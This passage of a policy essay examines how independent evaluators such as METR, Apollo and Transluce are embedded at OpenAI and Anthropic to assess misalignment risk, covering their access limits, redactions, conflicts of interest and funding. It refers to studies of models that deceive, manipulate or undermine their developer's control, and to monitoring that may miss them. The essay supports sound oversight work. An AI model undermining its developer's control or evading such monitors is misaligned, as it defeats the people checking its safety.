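| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
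| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | As above, and OpenAI may have to confirm what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | As above, and no results on models used only internally |
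| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's software | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish lessons |

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each pilot and comments that Goodfire's resembles contract work. Such work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns less from it than it would from an independent assessment.

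Of the assessors, Apollo has the clearest limits on whom it can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Those terms would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work.

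Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, Apollo could report an engineer's claim that a monitor was off for a weekend if the system's records showed the gap. If no records existed, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

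Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

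The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the public benefit of embedding Transluce. Transluce's staff will see at least one such model, which no outsider could otherwise test, but the public will learn only about models already on the market. The board committee could act on the unpublished results, so the pilot may improve safety more than it improves public knowledge.

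OpenAI had set out its own principles for assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they included time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a broken promise, because the company could announce a fix before the public hears about the problem.

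### Who can end the relationship

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiner, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. In September, before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Dismissing METR after a harsh report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But Anthropic could reduce the embarrassment by waiting and then choosing another evaluator, which would still satisfy the White House accord.

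At least two of OpenAI's pilots expire after a fixed time, so OpenAI doesn't need to dismiss an evaluator to end them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't agreed the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while still hoping for better access, and this future access takes the place of future fees in the incentive formula from Gujarat.

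### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about risk several times, with different levels of access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

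METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Despite its limited access, METR had found a concrete error and a weak argument.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered a harder subject. It appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, which the reviewers hadn't had. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions.

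Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly, and that their known misalignment should do little damage. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. A model might misbehave only in particular situations, but Anthropic expects little harm from this, partly because its monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe.

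Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

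If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the public's reassurance will probably not last, since each more capable version needs a new assessment. A developer that could show its safeguards worked would have a stronger case for the next model too.

The reviewers also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

chance of high risk after a reassuring review = h × m ÷ (h × m + (1 − h) × c)

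where h is the chance of high risk before the review, m is the chance that the reviewer misses a high risk, and c is the chance that the reviewer correctly clears a safe model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 5 percent and c is 95 percent. If the reviewer would miss 60 percent of dangerous models, a reassuring review lowers the chance of high risk only to 3.2 percent. If the reviewer would miss 10 percent, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. Nobody knows METR's actual miss rate, m. Evaluators could estimate it by deliberately training some models to misbehave and measuring how often reviewers find them without being told which models they are.

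### What greater access added

METR used much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

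This disagreement matters more than a complaint about a survey, because a threshold is useful only if the company recognises when it has crossed it, and here an outsider read the evidence differently. NPR reported that METR's assessment had prompted concern about how close companies were to having AI build its successors, and that some people were calling for new regulation. The assessment therefore gave people outside Anthropic information they could act on, which many audits do not do.

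Readers still couldn't see much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the danger worse. METR said which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion, but they can't check without seeing it.

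Redaction apparently mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report disclosed. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that the public has to take more on trust.

In the May, October and November reviews, METR faulted Anthropic's evidence or reasoning but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest evaluator would reach these conclusions if the models really were low-risk, and so would one that felt free to criticise a company's methods but not to reject its main conclusion. The reviews show that METR will publish unwelcome findings, which Gujarat's old auditors rarely did, but not what it would do if it thought a company should stop using a model.

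### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how strong a conclusion an audit of a frontier developer can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

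AAL-1 matched the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

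METR's October review probably reached AAL-1 at most, because the reviewers worked only from a document Anthropic wrote. The November assessment is closer to AAL-2, although it focused on one kind of risk. Neither could rule out deception. If Anthropic had deliberately left a serious incident out of its risk report, the October reviewers would have had little chance of finding it.

The levels would also stop a company from presenting a short review as a full audit. The levels don't measure an evaluator's honesty or skill, so an evaluator with AAL-2 access could still write a lenient report. Evaluators' staff co-wrote the paper, so they helped design the scale for grading their own work.

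### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have also written rules about their independence. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that assess AI, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, in December 2025. Transluce has promised to document its pilot at OpenAI using AEF-1.

Under AEF-1, the company being assessed may not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For most other ties, the standard requires only disclosure. For example, the evaluator must disclose whether the company or a competitor owns part of it, whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor, and whether close family of its staff hold certain shares. Readers can then decide how much a tie matters, provided that the checklist covers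 it.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter of September 18, 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want evaluators to keep editorial control and do no other significant business with the company they assess. They think the company should embed evaluators from several organisations, give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors, and let them speak to staff one on one. The company should have limited time to redact a report, and only to protect critical interests such as customers' data and public safety. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

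More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for evaluators, such as Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, and Charles Foster of METR. Evaluators would gain from a rule requiring every frontier company to embed them, though the public could too.

Two months later, Transluce accepted terms for a limited pilot that fell short of the letter's conditions, and openly said they were not comparable to employee-level access. Those conditions aren't a minimum if evaluators will work without them, though a limited pilot may be better than none. Because so few organisations are qualified, several refusing together would put more pressure on OpenAI than a letter does.

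### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules create an appearance of independence. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps connections among the Forum's 12 members, AI companies and charities. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He built the map with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors, so each connection needs checking before anyone relies on it.

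One test for such ties, from METR's policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if oil companies' shareholders funded the groups assessing oil companies. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the rule on its funding page doesn't mention investors, so it wouldn't cover a donor who owned shares in Anthropic but didn't work there.

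People involved with the Forum answered by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) then criticised the standard itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for an AI company during the evaluation, so someone who left the company a month ago, or is negotiating to join it, could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months.

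Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's website confirms that Cunningham works there, and the report confirms that OpenAI took part. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI. He also says that Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

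Job talks are a more serious conflict because the evaluator could gain personally from pleasing the company. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, although the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". His source is the list of disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. Disclosing the talks let Bak-Coleman object, but taking the evaluator off the team would have removed the conflict.

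An evaluator may also be partly owned by a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't by itself bar the work. Anthropic might benefit from a damaging report on OpenAI, so such a stake could make an evaluator too harsh. Goodfire also had a reason to be lenient, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence, but it may still hope for another offer.

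Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator, and that it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. The access problem is harder to fix, because disclosure doesn't oblige a company to invite an evaluator back.

Some ties are even less direct. According to Bak-Coleman, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board. Dattani also co-founded AIUC, the AI insurance start-up, whose investors include a co-founder of Anthropic. The AEF-1 question about employment wouldn't reveal this connection because it applies only to staff working on the evaluation, though METR's board may have no influence over individual findings. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

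### Ties and biased findings

None of these examples shows that an evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He has shown that AEF-1 doesn't cover some ties that medical and scientific journals would ask about. To show bias, he would also need to point to a conclusion softer or harsher than the evidence justified.

These ties could also bias evaluators in opposite directions. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic might be lenient. But many evaluators and their donors entered the field because they fear an AI catastrophe, which could make them too ready to find danger. An evaluator with both biases might exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being too generous to the companies it knows best.

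Evaluators could test for bias without publishing confidential evidence. Each team member could write down a judgement before the team discusses it, and the team could then publish whether members with ties to the company rated the risk lower. One assessment by a team of six would prove little, but a pattern could emerge over many assessments. A company could also give the same private evidence to a second organisation to assess independently.

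### Pooled funding and other remedies

Pooled funding would help evaluators that depend on payments from developers. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from each of three AI companies. If one leaves after a bad report, the evaluator loses a third of its income. If six companies instead committed equal amounts to a common fund for three years, and an independent board distributed the money, the evaluator would lose nothing until the commitments ended. If one company then left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and the board could spread the cut across all the evaluators. A compulsory levy would prevent even that loss. As with Gujarat's central payments, though, pooled funding is a weak remedy if companies can still choose a lenient evaluator.

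A pool would change less for METR and Transluce, which already refuse payment for this work. It could end METR's reliance on free computing by paying the normal price for it, and could replace some donations from people who own shares in AI companies. It couldn't give either group a right to return to a company that no longer wanted it there.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and evaluators in either direction, and OpenAI's terms for its pilots include them. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used by two American heart associations, which let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could likewise let a recent OpenAI employee explain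 how the company's systems work but leave the conclusions to others. Job talks need a stricter rule, since an evaluator can postpone them until the assessment is over. California will ban such talks for the auditors it registers.

Hiring several evaluators is most useful when they answer the same question. OpenAI has hired four, but mostly for different tasks, so the others could easily miss a mistake by one of them. Apollo's and METR's work overlaps most, because both will look for misbehaviour during training, and OpenAI could let each check part of the other's work. The links in Bak-Coleman's map matter even if every evaluator is honest, because organisations that share donors, former colleagues and assumptions may also share blind spots. At least one evaluator should come from outside that network.

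Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Her point about repeatable tests applies to every remedy, since a second team can't confirm a result if the first team didn't record its method.

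A law could oblige companies to admit government assessors, giving them the power of entry that bank examiners have and METR lacks. But government assessors have their own conflicts of interest, since a government may want its AI industry to grow or may depend on a company's models for defence. They would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. A law could instead give private evaluators a right of entry and let a public body decide which evaluator goes to which company. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. If such a body also assigned the evaluators, a company could no longer punish METR for a harsh report by inviting another evaluator.
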